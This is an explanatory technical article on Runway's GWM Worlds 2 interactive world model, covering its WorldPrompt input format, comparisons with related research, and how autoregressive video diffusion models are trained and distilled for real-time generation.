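# GWM Worlds 2, Runway's real-time interactive world model

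## What Runway released and what a world model is

GWM Worlds 2 is an AI model that generates video and sound continuously while a person steers what happens on screen. Runway, which develops AI video generators, announced it on 3 September 2026 as a research preview. The video is 720p at 24 frames per second, with audio at 48,000 Hz, and a session has no preset length. GWM stands for General World Model, Runway's name for a line of research it began in 2023. Nearly everything public about the model comes from Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), a web page with demonstration clips and a short technical description.

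A user first defines a world's setting, people, objects, visual style, physical rules and background sound. During the session, the user controls it by moving the camera and entering text actions, which are free-form descriptions of events. A text action can direct one subject, such as a character who slashes with a sword or answers a question, or change the whole scene, as when a room floods or a dust storm rolls in. In one of Runway's clips, a player has a survivor walk through a desert and thrust a spear, while a second person, acting as director, makes the campfire flare up and turns the sunset into a starry night.

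The public cannot use the model. Runway's announcement ends with a contact form and has no sign-up link, price or download. A week later, Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) said the company had "released" GWM Worlds 2, but the word seems to refer to the announcement. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* has more than thirty entries between 15 September and 20 November 2026, many for other companies' models, but none for GWM Worlds 2. Runway's *Our Research* still listed the model as a research preview in mid-November, and the announcement carried the same label on 25 November. Runway has not said whom it admits through the form or whether it plans a general release.

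Runway sells access to a related model for talking characters, and anyone can download the weights of its robot-control model (*Praxis-1 is now available*). For GWM Worlds 2, outsiders can watch clips that Runway picked, but they have no open way to try the same prompts themselves.

### World models

Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) defines a world model as a system that builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to simulate what happens there next. If a person can steer the model, the simulation includes the effects of that person's actions.

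Suppose the opening image shows a woman in a hallway, facing a closed door, and the user enters the action "the woman opens the door". The model has to generate her hand on the handle, the door swinging, light from the next room falling across the floor, and perhaps a creak from the hinge. The image doesn't show the next room, so the model has to invent one that suits the hallway. An ordinary video generator could make a similar clip from a single prompt, but here the user sees the door open before deciding whether the woman walks through or slams it shut, and the model has to continue from either choice.

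It is harder to tell how much of an "internal representation" the model uses to produce such a video. Runway wrote in 2023 that its video generator Gen-2 had developed "some understanding of physics and motion", reasoning that it could not otherwise make realistic clips. Runway went further in *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026), writing that video models at sufficient scale begin to represent how the world works. Both claims are inferred from how the output looks, and neither post reports a test of what the network has encoded. A model trained on many videos of opening doors might produce a convincing one without representing physics internally. The term "world model" is safer as a description of what the system does, which is to predict how a scene changes when someone acts in it.

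### How a diffusion model makes video

GWM Worlds 2 is a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture or a sound remains. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, set out the standard form of the method. In training, a program takes a real video x₀ and mixes random noise ε into it:

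x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The index t marks how far the noising has gone, and α_t and σ_t set how much video and how much noise the mixture contains. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the noise the program added.

Generation reverses the process. The program starts with pure noise, uses the network to identify which part is noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. The network also takes a text prompt as input, which guides the result toward a hallway, for example, rather than a beach. Diffusion is slow because each step requires a full pass through a large network, and the original model that Yin and colleagues worked with needed 50 steps. In its real-time research, Runway uses flow matching, a closely related method that also removes noise over many steps.

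The network works on a compressed form of video rather than on pixels. A 720p frame has 1280 × 720, or 921,600, pixels, so video at 24 frames per second has about 22 million pixels a second, each with three colour values. Developers therefore train a separate compressor, whose encoder turns video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents. The diffusion model learns to generate latents, and the compressor's decoder turns them back into video. Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind said in a 2026 talk for the conference organiser AI Engineer that formats such as JPEG also make files small but can obscure the structure that a generative model needs to learn, so it is better to train a compressor whose output is easy to model.

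Yin and colleagues note that the compressor usually shrinks video in time as well as space, so one latent frame can represent several video frames. Runway has not published the compression ratio for GWM Worlds 2, but it states that the model has separate decoders for video and audio.

### Generating a clip at once or step by step

Most video generators produce all the frames of a clip at once. The frames start as noise and become clear in parallel, and the network can use any frame while it works on any other. Such a model is called bidirectional because information flows both forwards and backwards in time. In the hallway clip, the network generates the frame in which the woman reaches for the handle at the same time as the frame in which the door stands open, so it can make the two consistent. The results are good, and the dominant open-source video models still work this way, according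 to *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026).

A bidirectional model cannot respond to a live user, however fast the hardware, because generating the first second requires the inputs for the tenth, which the user has not chosen yet. Long clips are also difficult because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of frames, so a clip twice as long takes roughly four times as much computation.

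An autoregressive model generates one step at a time, and each step depends only on what came before. The user can watch the first frame while the model makes the next, and a new instruction can take effect at the next step. In 2024, Yin and colleagues compared their bidirectional model with an autoregressive model they derived from it. The bidirectional model took 219 seconds to produce 128 frames, and the viewer saw nothing until it finished. The autoregressive model showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then continued at about 9.4 frames per second on a single graphics processor. GWM Worlds 2 runs at 24 frames per second, though Runway does not state on what hardware.

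In autoregressive generation, the model can't revise frames the user has already seen. If a door handle comes out slightly warped, the next frame starts from the warped handle, and the errors can accumulate until the picture becomes incoherent. Researchers call this decline "drift", and much of the work on real-time video goes into limiting it.

GWM Worlds 2 is an autoregressive diffusion model, meaning that it generates frames in sequence and uses diffusion to make each one. Developers of such models can also choose how many frames to generate per step. *FastFrames* (2026), a paper on cutting the delay in interactive video, distinguishes models that generate three latent frames per step, which are easier to train, from models that generate one, which react faster. Runway describes GWM Worlds 2 as working frame by frame. The company started with a bidirectional model and made it autoregressive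 through further training.

### A generated world and a game engine

A conventional video game, by contrast, would keep an entry in memory recording that the hallway door is closed, and perhaps another recording that it is locked. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) describes the loop that every game repeats. The game updates its state from the player's input, then draws that state on the screen. Programmers write the rules for both steps by hand.

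*From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interactive world models, gives an example from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine first checks the character's stamina, the cooldown timers, and whether the boss's position and current movement leave it open to attack. It then applies the combat rules to determine the result, which may be a miss, damage, an interrupted movement or a new phase of the fight. The engine draws the result only after these steps.

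Runway describes no such ledger inside GWM Worlds 2. The model generates each new frame from the written description of the world, the opening image, the current inputs and a limited run of earlier frames. Li and colleagues call the state of the world in such designs "entangled in observations", meaning that the model's only information about the present state is what is visible in recent frames. Their survey came out seven weeks before GWM Worlds 2, but the term largely fits, except that Runway's written description of the world also stays available throughout.

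A generative model can make mistakes when an outcome depends on facts that no frame shows. Li and colleagues point out that the same strike may kill an enemy or merely wound it, depending on how much health the enemy has left, and two enemies with different amounts of health can look identical. The model can also lose track of things that are out of view. If the woman opens the door, walks down the hallway and comes back a few minutes later, a game engine looks up the door's entry and draws it open. A generative model may no longer hold the frames in which she opened it, but it does keep the starting image, which shows the door closed. Players of Oasis, an early generated game in the style of Minecraft, encountered this kind of failure when they turned around and sometimes found themselves in a different place, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside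 major Gen-4.5 upgrades*.

GWM Worlds 2 also enforces rules less strictly than a game engine. A user can write that gravity behaves as it does on Earth, and Runway has trained the model to follow such sentences, but Runway describes no code that would stop a cup from hanging in the air. Runway calls the model's long-term memory imperfect and says that making full use of text control can require external software to track the state of the world, a function that game engines have built in.

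Frames can hold a good deal of state, however. The 2024 game-engine paper describes a neural network that simulated the shooter *DOOM* in real time. The network kept count of health and ammunition, opened doors and maintained the game's state over long stretches of play. But *DOOM* is a favourable case, because the game shows both counts on the screen and the network had to learn only one game.

A generated world allows a wider range of events than a game engine does, because nobody has to plan for them in advance. In an engine, a hallway can flood only if someone has built the water, the way it moves and its effect on the furniture. In GWM Worlds 2, the user can request the flood in a sentence, though it may look wrong or disappear once the camera turns.

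### From General World Models to GWM Worlds 2

Anastasis Germanidis announced Runway's world model research programme on 11 December 2023, in the post that also defined the term. Earlier world models had been limited to narrow settings, such as simple video games or driving, and Runway now aimed to build one for a wide range of situations. Germanidis called Gen-2 a "very early and limited" form of world model that still handled complex camera and object movement poorly. The problems he listed included producing consistent maps of an environment, making it possible to move and act within it, and modelling human behaviour realistically.

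Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) followed two years later. GWM-1 was a family of three models trained separately from a common base: GWM Worlds for places to explore, GWM Avatars for conversational characters, and GWM Robotics for predicting the results of a robot's movements. Runway has since renamed GWM Avatars as Runway Characters, and this is the one it sells access to. The company eventually wants to merge the three into one model but had not done so by May 2026. Runway Game Worlds, an interactive storytelling product listed under August 2025 in Runway's *Research Papers*, is not part of the family despite its similar name.

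The first GWM Worlds took a static scene and generated the surroundings as the user moved through it. Runway stressed consistency most, saying that a user who turned around would find the same things there. The user could also set some physical conditions in the prompt, such as whether the moving figure rode a bicycle or flew. Runway published no measurements with these claims, and its admission about memory in the second version suggests that the consistency has limits.

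GWM Worlds 2 adds generated sound and control over events. GWM-1 already accepted audio from the user as a control signal to drive a character, but GWM Worlds 2 generates speech, effects and ambient noise along with the picture. Users mainly travelled through a scene in the first version. They can now make a particular character speak or fight, or change the weather, in the middle of a session, using an input format that Runway calls WorldPrompt.

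Runway has not named the model underlying GWM Worlds 2, describing it only as "our foundational audio-video generation model". It built the earlier GWM-1 on Gen-4.5, its main video generator at the time. Gen-4.5 is a plausible candidate here too, since it gained native audio in December 2025 and Runway cited it, a week after announcing GWM Worlds 2, as an example of the base models in its real-time work. A newer, unannounced model would fit the description equally well. The announcement gives no parameter count and only one example of the training data: a street sweeper and a woman in a green trench coat talking on a wet pavement.

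## Describing a world and its events for the model

GWM Worlds 2 takes its instructions in a format called WorldPrompt. Runway divided the format into two layers, one for what persists in a world and one for what changes over time. The persistent layer holds a text called the genesis prompt and an opening image called the first frame. The event layer holds text actions with start and end times, and a continuous stream of camera movement.

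The genesis prompt has three parts. A scene description covers the environment, its layout and materials, the light and the background sound. A list of subjects covers everyone and everything that can take part in events, with attributes such as clothing or voice. Runway's "laws" are conventions that hold throughout, such as gravity, collisions, a character's abilities and the camera's perspective.

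The first frame fixes details that the text doesn't specify, such as a character's exact face or where the furniture stands. A user can instead start from existing video and audio, but GWM Worlds 2 accepts no other reference images. If a character who isn't in the first frame appears later, the user can only describe them in words, and the model invents the face.

Several text actions, addressed to different subjects or to the scene, can run at once. Speech is also specified through text actions, which contain the line to be said, while the subject's description indicates the voice. Camera input instead gives the viewpoint's translation (how it moves through space) and rotation (how it turns) for every frame, so the user can look left while the character runs straight ahead.

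In Runway's description, the persistent layer is the text and image that a session starts with, and Runway mentions no step that rewrites either one as events unfold. gen-ai.news' *Runway’s WorldPrompt and the Engineering of Real-Time Worlds* (2026), a summary of a technical discussion on the site Latent Space, describes persistent context more broadly, as the model retaining the state of a scene across time.

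### The street sweeper

Runway's worked example, the street-corner conversation, comes from its training data. It shows how Runway labels video but isn't evidence of what the model can generate.

The scene is a wet pavement lined with brick buildings and potted bushes, beside an asphalt road with yellow lines and scattered autumn leaves. One subject is a street sweeper who wears an orange high-visibility vest, holds a broom and a dustpan, and has a male voice. The other is a woman with a ponytail, a green trench coat and a female voice. Under the heading "Law", Runway specifies that gravity works as on Earth, so the leaves lie flat, and that the camera follows the woman in third person.

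The event stream consists of eight actions. The table below uses Runway's labels, some shortened. The times are invented for illustration, and the order and speakers are inferred from the conversation.

| Subject | Action | Start (s) | End (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeper | sweeps leaves | 0 | 3 |
| Woman | moves | 0 | 2 |
| Woman | "Excuse me…" | 1 | 3 |
| Sweeper | "Just head straight down…" | 3 | 6 |
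| Sweeper | points forward | 4 | 6 |
| Woman | "Thank…" | 6 | 7 |
| Sweeper | sweeps leaves | 6 | 10 |
| Woman | moves forward | 7 | 10 |

With these timings, the sweeper is talking and pointing at frame 120, five seconds in. For that frame, the model receives the texts for both actions, the camera input and the whole persistent layer. It receives nothing about the woman's thanks, which come a second later. A single caption for the whole clip would include all of this without specifying when the sweeper's arm goes up.

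Even in this example, the two layers overlap a little. Both affect the camera, since a law sets the perspective and the frame-by-frame input moves the viewpoint. The woman's lasting description also includes her walking down the pavement, while the timeline has separate actions for her movement. If she stops to ask the way, the description conflicts with the current action for a few seconds. Runway has not reported how the model resolves such conflicts.

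In a second example, this one generated by a model that Runway trained on the format, two people talk about a catch of fish. The timeline includes "keeps cleaning a fish" and "stands still near the…", so it lists actions even for a person who continues doing the same thing or does nothing.

### Putting a fact in the wrong layer

The following world is an illustration, written for this explanation and not taken from Runway:

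- Scene: the open deck of a small wooden ferry on a lake, in thick fog. The planks are wet, and a diesel engine throbs below.
- Subjects: the deckhand, a broad man of about sixty in yellow oilskins, with a hoarse male voice; the terrier, a small grey dog with a torn left ear.
- Laws: the deck rocks slowly and loose objects slide with it. The viewpoint is that of a seated passenger.
- First frame: the deckhand at the rail, with the terrier beside a coil of rope.
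- Actions: the deckhand coils the rope (0–8 seconds) and says "Ten minutes to the landing" (3–5). The ferry's horn sounds (6–8). The terrier lifts its head and barks (7–9). The fog thins until the far shore appears (10–16).
- Camera: still for six seconds, then a turn to the right over the next two.

If the author moves the horn into the scene description, the sentence "the ferry's horn sounds" applies to every frame and specifies no time. The model might sound the horn at once, repeat it throughout the crossing, or leave it out, so the terrier may bark at seven seconds without a horn to react to.

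Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *H3-World*, tested a similar error with camera movement. They asked MiniMax-H3, a bidirectional video generator with 33 billion parameters, for a clip of about five seconds in which the camera pans sharply left and then, after about two seconds, sharply right. They scored the clip by adding up the picture's sideways movement, counting left turns as positive and right turns as negative. When one prompt covered the whole clip, the score was 0.0 before the switch and −17.3 after it, so the left turn never happened. When they gave each short interval its own text and trained a small set of added parameters, the scores became +52.7 and −106.0.

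The single prompt worked in some cases. When the researchers reversed the order, it produced both turns in the right sequence, though at about a fifth of the trained model's strength. When the camera had to turn one way throughout, it did as well as the trained version. A description that applies to the whole clip can evidently direct a movement that lasts the whole clip, but it is less effective when the movement has to change at a given moment. Without the extra training, the model barely moved the camera even when it received the interval texts. Runway likewise had to train its model on WorldPrompt before the model could use it. The H3-World result comes from a single switching schedule, run in both orders, on a model that generates whole clips, so it supports the reasoning behind WorldPrompt but does not measure GWM Worlds 2.

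The opposite mistake, writing a lasting trait as a timed action, takes longer to show. If the author describes the terrier's grey coat and torn ear in an action lasting from 0 to 5 seconds, that text stops reaching the model after five seconds. The dog probably keeps its looks for a while, because recent frames still show it. But if it trots behind the wheelhouse and returns a minute later, the model has only the first frame to indicate what it looked like. If the dog wasn't in that frame, the model has neither an image nor a description to work from.

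The thinning fog fits neither layer well because it is an event, which belongs among the actions, but its result should last. Once the action ends at 16 seconds, the genesis prompt still describes thick fog, the first frame still shows it, and only the recent frames show a clear lake. The author could leave the weather out of the genesis prompt, or keep issuing actions that describe clear air. Either way, something outside the model has to record that the fog has gone, which is one use for the external software, or harness, that Runway says full text control can require.

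### The same division as an equation

Alibaba's Wan Team published a formal version of the idea in July 2026, before Runway's announcement. In the Wan Team's *Video = World + Event Stream* (2026), the researchers describe Wan-Streamer v0.3, a model that generates a character who talks with the user over live video. They treat any video as a persistent world in which events unfold, and they write the world as a record with several fields:

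W = {w_j}, with j in S(W)

Each w_j is one field, such as the layout of a room, the background sound or a character's appearance. S(W) is the list of fields that this particular world uses. The list can differ from clip to clip. An event is a record with three entries:

e_k = (τ_k, c_k, d_k)

Here τ_k is the interval when event k is active, and d_k is a free-form description of what happens. The entry c_k names the character involved, or is ∅ if the event belongs to no character. In the ferry world, the bark would be (7–9 seconds, terrier, "lifts its head and barks") and the horn (6–8 seconds, ∅, "the ferry's horn sounds").

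The model then generates the event stream one step at a time:

p(e_1:K | W, x_1:K) = ∏ p(e_k | W, x_≤k, e_<k), for k = 1 to K

The letter p is the probability the model assigns, and the vertical bar means "given". K is the number of steps, each 160 milliseconds long in Wan-Streamer. The whole stream is e_1:K, and e_<k is the part before step k. The input is x, which in a conversation is the user's text, voice and video. All of the input is x_1:K, and x_≤k is the input through step k. The sign ∏ means that the terms are multiplied. With two steps, the right-hand side is p(e_1 | W, x_1) times p(e_2 | W, x_1, x_2, e_1).

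The probability of any sequence can be written as a product of this kind. The substantive assumption is that each factor uses x_≤k instead of the general rule's x_1:K, so the response at each step depends only on input that has already arrived, as it must in a live conversation. Every factor also includes W, so the description of the world stays available throughout.

The two definitions use e_k differently. In the record, e_k is a labelled event that may last several seconds. In the product, it is everything the model outputs in one 160-millisecond step, including text, audio and video. A two-second spoken line is therefore one event in the record but takes up about twelve steps in the product.

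WorldPrompt and the Wan Team's format both use ordinary language, attach each event to a character or to none, allow events to overlap, and put speech in the event stream. WorldPrompt has an explicit place for laws, which the Wan Team's usual list of fields lacks, though that list is open to additions. WorldPrompt also includes an opening image in the persistent layer. The Wan Team describes camera motion in words, as a kind of event, while Runway supplies it frame by frame.

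The larger difference is in who decides what happens. Wan-Streamer chooses its character's speech and behaviour in response to the user, and writes behaviour in parentheses, as in "(frowning slightly) What did you say?" GWM Worlds 2 receives its events from outside. Runway gives no equation, but its description corresponds to something like this:

p(v_1:T | W, a_1:T) = ∏ p(v_t | W, a_t, v_<t), for t = 1 to T

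T is the number of frames, v_t is the picture and sound generated for frame t, and W is now the genesis prompt with the first frame. a_t is the text actions and camera input that apply to frame t, and v_<t is the earlier frames, of which the model keeps only a limited run. The actions are to the right of the bar because they are given to the model, so in this format the deckhand has a reply only if someone supplies one.

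The Wan Team published first, but Runway could easily have arrived at the same division independently, since screenwriters have long kept descriptions of places and characters apart from action and dialogue. Neither group has published a test comparing its format with ordinary captions using the same model and data, so the effect of the division itself is unknown.

### Free text or fixed controls

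Text control of a live generated world predates both formats. Ball and Spencer (2025) described Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3 as having "promptable world events". Runway's GWM-1 took camera poses, robot commands and audio as actions. Unlike those signals, free text lets a user request an event that nobody planned for.

Zhu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured part of that advantage in *Incantation*. They built a world model of boss fights in the game *Elden Ring* and trained two versions that differed only in their controls. One version received a short phrase for each fighter every quarter of a second, and the other received a code number for each action. Three annotators, who did not know which version had made each clip, judged whether the requested action occurred. Partial performances counted as successes. On common actions from the training data, the text version succeeded 95%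 of the time and the code version 89%. When the researchers requested moves that the training data contained only for a different boss, the text version succeeded 89% of the time and the code version 43%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested commands with new wording, where text scored 90% and codes 0%. The codes were bound to fail, because a list of codes has no number for a new phrase. The new phrases were also close to the old ones, such as "dual light blade throw" for "double light blade throw", so the 90% measures tolerance for rewording, not how the model would handle an event it had never seen. Zhu and colleagues see no advantage for language when there is only one character to control, and they suggest a separate numerical channel for precise camera movement. Runway also uses a separate numerical channel for its camera.

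Text is also slow to enter. In the two seconds a player takes to type "the guard ducks", 48 frames go by, and Runway considers typing too slow for real-time play. Text can also be ambiguous. "Turn left a little" might mean five degrees or thirty, and "the man steps back" is unclear in a scene with two men. Addressing each action to a subject makes it clear which man is meant, but doesn't specify how far to turn.

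The Zing Team's *Zing-0.5* (2026), published twelve days after Runway's announcement, describes a 5-billion-parameter world model from SeedLeap.ai that divides the controls differently. The keys W, A, S and D control movement, I, J, K and L turn the view, and text controls everything else. Each key has a strength of zero or more, so the model receives eight numbers that can express a slow or fast turn, and several keys can be active at once. In one demonstration, a user steers a sled through snow while typed instructions make the rider cheer and open an umbrella, and generation continues without a restart.

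The Zing Team considered using camera positions and rejected them. Developers usually have to estimate these positions from video, which introduces errors. During play, a system that uses camera positions typically converts each key press into the next position on a planned path. If the generated picture strays from that path, every later position fails to match the screen, and the gap can widen. A text event that moves the viewpoint, such as a character taking flight, adds to the problem. The team reasons from the design and reports no direct test of the two schemes. The argument might apply to GWM Worlds 2 if Runway's camera numbers describe positions along a path rather than only the change since the last frame, but Runway hasn't specified which they describe.

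*Zing-0.5* also uses text differently from WorldPrompt. Each interval has one prompt, which in training describes the event together with the relevant scene, subject and viewpoint. A new prompt replaces the old one, while the model keeps its stored visual context. Anything that should last must therefore appear again in the new prompt or survive in that context. WorldPrompt keeps the genesis prompt in place so the user does not have to repeat it, but the prompt remains even when it has gone out of date, as with the fog. The Zing Team acknowledges a related gap in its model, which does not separately track object states or enforce rules.

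A developer can use a keyboard without committing to fixed controls. In *Zing-0.5*, a key press changes a number, whereas in Runway's demo it sends a prewritten sentence. Chen and colleagues also convert key presses into sentences, by joining one of nine phrases for the character to one of sixteen for the camera. Their training data contained 83 of the 135 valid combinations, and in their published examples the model also followed one that was missing from the data. Sending a prewritten sentence is as quick as pressing a button, but the player can choose only among the events that someone prepared.

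### Drafting a world from one sentence

Writing a full WorldPrompt by hand takes some effort, so Runway's demo includes an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The user types a short request, such as Runway's example, "third person perspective dirt bike in a snowy landscape". The system generates a first frame, drafts the genesis prompt, writes actions for the subjects, and assigns those actions to keys. The user can edit all of it before starting. Runway says this takes seconds. It does not name the language model or the image generator.

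The request about the dirt bike specifies the vehicle, the setting and the camera's perspective. The assistant has to supply the rest, which might include the rider's clothes, the slope of the ground, the sound of the engine and a law about how tyres grip snow. It also decides which actions get a key. If it prepares "accelerates" and "jumps" but no braking action, the player has no quick way to stop until someone adds one.

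The picture and the text also have to agree, because the model uses both for the whole session. If the image shows a red bike and the text describes a blue one, the model starts with contradictory instructions. Runway lists the image before the genesis prompt. That order would let the assistant write its description from the finished picture, but Runway does not say whether it does.

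## Training a video model to generate in real time

Runway made GWM Worlds 2 in two steps. It first finetuned its existing audio-video generator on WorldPrompt, continuing the model's training on examples in that format. The finetuned model, which generated the clip about the catch of fish, was still bidirectional, so it produced clips of a fixed length and was too slow for live use. Runway then turned it into the autoregressive GWM Worlds 2 through post-training, a broad term for further training that changes how an already capable model works.

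The announcement doesn't explain the second step. *Towards Instant Video Generation*, which Runway published a week later, outlines how the company makes its video models generate in real time. Runway first trains the model to generate each frame from the frames before it (teacher forcing). It then uses distillation to reduce the number of denoising steps. During distillation, the model is given real video as context at first, and later its own output in increasingly long sequences.

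The post names GWM Worlds 2 as a recent release but describes a general approach, so applying the recipe to this model is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the starting point and the result are the same, and because *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stages for the interface generator that Runway released in the same week. Some settings must differ, because the model in the post takes one caption at the start and keeps every earlier latent in context, while GWM Worlds 2 accepts new text actions throughout and drops old frames.

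Finetuning on WorldPrompt before the conversion helps because distillation uses a bidirectional model as the teacher. A teacher that had not been trained on the format could give no useful signal about whether the street sweeper points at the right moment. Runway does not give this reason or say whether the finetuned model served as the teacher.

### Making the model causal

In teacher forcing, the network learns to remove noise added to one latent frame of a real clip, using the clean frames before it. A mask blocks the network from using any later frame, which makes the model causal. The "teacher" in the name is the real video, not the teacher model that appears later in the recipe. Because the whole clip exists beforehand, the network can train on all its frames in parallel. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes the method as the standard training stage for current autoregressive video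 diffusion models.

Runway uses flow matching but has not published its loss, the quantity that training reduces. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-rCM*, give a common form. The program mixes noise into frame i along a straight line:

x_t^i = (1 − t) x_0^i + t ε^i

Here x_0^i is the clean latent frame, ε^i is random noise of the same size, and t is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network predicts the direction from the clean frame to the noise, which is ε^i − x_0^i. The loss is

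L(θ) = E[ w(t) ‖ u_θ(x_t^i, t, x_0^<i) − (ε^i − x_0^i) ‖² ]

θ stands for the network's weights, and u_θ is its prediction, which it makes from the noisy frame, the noise level and the clean earlier frames x_0^<i. The double bars with the square add up the squared differences over all the numbers in the frame. w(t) sets how much each noise level counts, and E is the average over training clips, noise and noise levels. The network also receives the text and camera inputs, which the formula leaves out.

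For example, suppose a frame is a single number, with x_0 = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.25. The noisy value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3. To generate the frame, the program subtracts t times the prediction from the noisy value, which gives 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2. If the network predicts −2.6, the squared error is 0.16 and the program generates 1.9.

The model needs this stage to run live, but losing access to later frames can make its video worse. Yin and colleagues, whose 2024 model CausVid supplied much of the method, found that a bidirectional model they simply finetuned to be causal performed substantially worse than the original, and its picture deteriorated quickly as the clip went on. Runway writes that its architecture adapted "cleanly" without losing its strengths, but has published no measurements of the model before and after.

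### How small errors compound

The deterioration comes largely from exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In training, the earlier frames are always real, but in a live session the model has generated them itself, and they contain small mistakes.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real model. Suppose that the network makes each new frame 0.1% too bright, and let e_n be the total error in brightness after n frames:

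e_n = a × e_(n−1) + 0.1%

The factor a is the share of the previous frame's error that carries over to the next frame. The network copies the error exactly when a = 1, amplifies it when a is above 1, and partly corrects it when a is below 1.

| Carry-over factor a | Error after 1 second (24 frames) | Error after 10 seconds (240 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1.00 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 1.02 | 3.0% | 574% |

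At a = 1.02, the picture is lost well before ten seconds, although each frame adds only a tiny new error. Halving that new error would delay the loss by only about 35 frames, or a second and a half. Bringing a below 1 helps far more, because the total error then levels off. Teacher forcing can't train the network to bring a below 1, since its context frames contain no errors to correct.

Real drift involves colour, shape and movement together, so no single factor describes it. Runway says a language model can write a correction partway through an answer, while a video model has to build on a flawed frame.

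### Cutting the number of steps

After teacher forcing, the model is causal but slow, because it needs many small steps to remove the noise. When a frame is nearly all noise, it could have come from many different clean frames, and the squared-error loss trains the network to predict their average. Removing all the noise in one step would therefore produce a blur. Small steps avoid the blur by determining a little more of the picture each time.

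Runway reduces generation to "a few steps" per frame but has not given the exact number for GWM Worlds 2. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer et al., 2026) reports four passes per latent frame for Runway's talking-character model, so a similar number is plausible for GWM Worlds 2.

Runway's technique, distribution matching distillation, compares the whole range of videos that the student and teacher would each produce, rather than making the student copy the teacher's clips one by one. It needs three networks. The student generates a video in a few steps. The teacher is a bidirectional diffusion model with frozen weights. The critic is another diffusion model, which keeps training on the student's latest output so that it represents what the student currently makes.

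A program adds noise to the student's video, which gives x_t, and runs the teacher and the critic on it. Each produces a score, the direction in which x_t would have to change to become more probable. The teacher's score points towards videos the teacher would make, and the critic's towards videos the student already makes. Zheng and colleagues write the gradient in a form equivalent to this:

∇_θ L = E[ w(t) ( s_critic(x_t, t) − s_teacher(x_t, t) ) · ∂x_t/∂θ ]

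θ is now the student's weights, and ∇_θ L is how the loss changes as each weight changes. s_critic and s_teacher are the two scores, w(t) is again a weight for the noise level, and E is the average over the student's videos, the added noise and the noise levels. The last factor, ∂x_t/∂θ, is how the noisy video changes when the student's weights change, and it carries the difference between the scores back through the student's network. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the student's videos shift towards the teacher's.

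The scores can come from an ordinary diffusion model. If the model predicts the noise ε̂ in x_t, the score is −ε̂/σ_t, where σ_t is the amount of noise in the mixture.

A second invented example shows why the critic is necessary. Let a video consist of one number, its brightness. After the program adds noise, the teacher's videos centre on 5 and the student's on 6, both in a bell curve with a variance of 1. For such a curve, the score at any point is the centre minus the point:

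- At a brightness of 6.5, the critic's score is −0.5 and the teacher's is −1.5. The difference is +1, so training lowers the brightness.
- At 5.5, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The difference is again +1.

Training makes all the student's videos darker by a similar amount and keeps their variety, until the two centres coincide and the difference is zero. If training used only the teacher's score, it would push every video towards a brightness of exactly 5.

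In practice, Yin and colleagues found that their student model's output was less diverse than the teacher's. They attributed this to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that the method reduces. Because this measure averages over the videos the student generates, it barely penalizes the student for leaving out a kind of video altogether. A world model with this problem might show a door opening in much the same way every time, but Runway has not reported whether GWM Worlds 2 has it.

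### Real context, then the model's own

Runway starts with off-policy distillation, in which the student predicts what follows from real earlier frames, as in teacher forcing, rather than from frames it generated itself. Because the student doesn't have to generate a sequence first, each round of training is quick and uses little memory. The resulting model is fast and has a small error per frame, but in a live session it still drifts away from anything it has trained on.

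In on-policy distillation, the student generates a rollout, a sequence in which each new latent frame becomes context for the next. The teacher and the critic then score that sequence, including its flaws. If the sweeper's broom starts to bend in the third frame and has melted by the thirtieth, the gradient now pushes against that outcome. This is the stage that can lower *a* in the earlier example. Because the teacher is bidirectional, its score for an early frame can also depend on later frames.

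Sending the gradient back through an entire rollout would take too much memory. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore passes it through only the last denoising step of each frame and blocks it from flowing into earlier frames. The number of steps varies at random, so every step is sometimes the last and gets trained. The student still trains on flawed context, but the gradient doesn't reach the earlier frame that introduced the flaw. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit what the model learns about long-range dependencies.

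They also measured the effect of on-policy training, using the open video model Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters and clips of about five seconds. They scored the clips with VBench, an automatic benchmark that rates picture quality and agreement with the prompt on a scale up to 100.

| Training | Denoising steps | Three latent frames at a time | One latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 50 | 83.58 | 80.34 |
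| Distribution matching on real context | 4 | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Distribution matching on the student's own output | 4 | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The original bidirectional model scored 84.26 in the same evaluation. When the models had to generate one latent frame at a time, the methods that used real context lost three to four points, because the same clip then takes more steps and errors have more chances to build up, while the on-policy model lost almost nothing. Runway describes GWM Worlds 2 as working frame by frame, the setting where this difference is largest. The result is consistent with Runway's statement that most of the gains come from on-policy distillation.

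Zheng and colleagues tested a close equivalent of skipping the off-policy stage. With one latent frame at a time, their model scored 82.62 when it went straight from teacher forcing to on-policy training, and 84.29 when they first trained it to generate in a few steps on real context. With three latent frames at a time, the direct route scored higher, 84.95 against 84.33, but it made water, hair and leaves look overly smooth, which the benchmark did not penalise.

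Their intermediate stage used consistency distillation, which trains the student to produce the same finished frame from neighbouring points on the teacher's denoising path. The experiment supports using an intermediate stage to train frame-by-frame models, but it doesn't test Runway's version of that stage.

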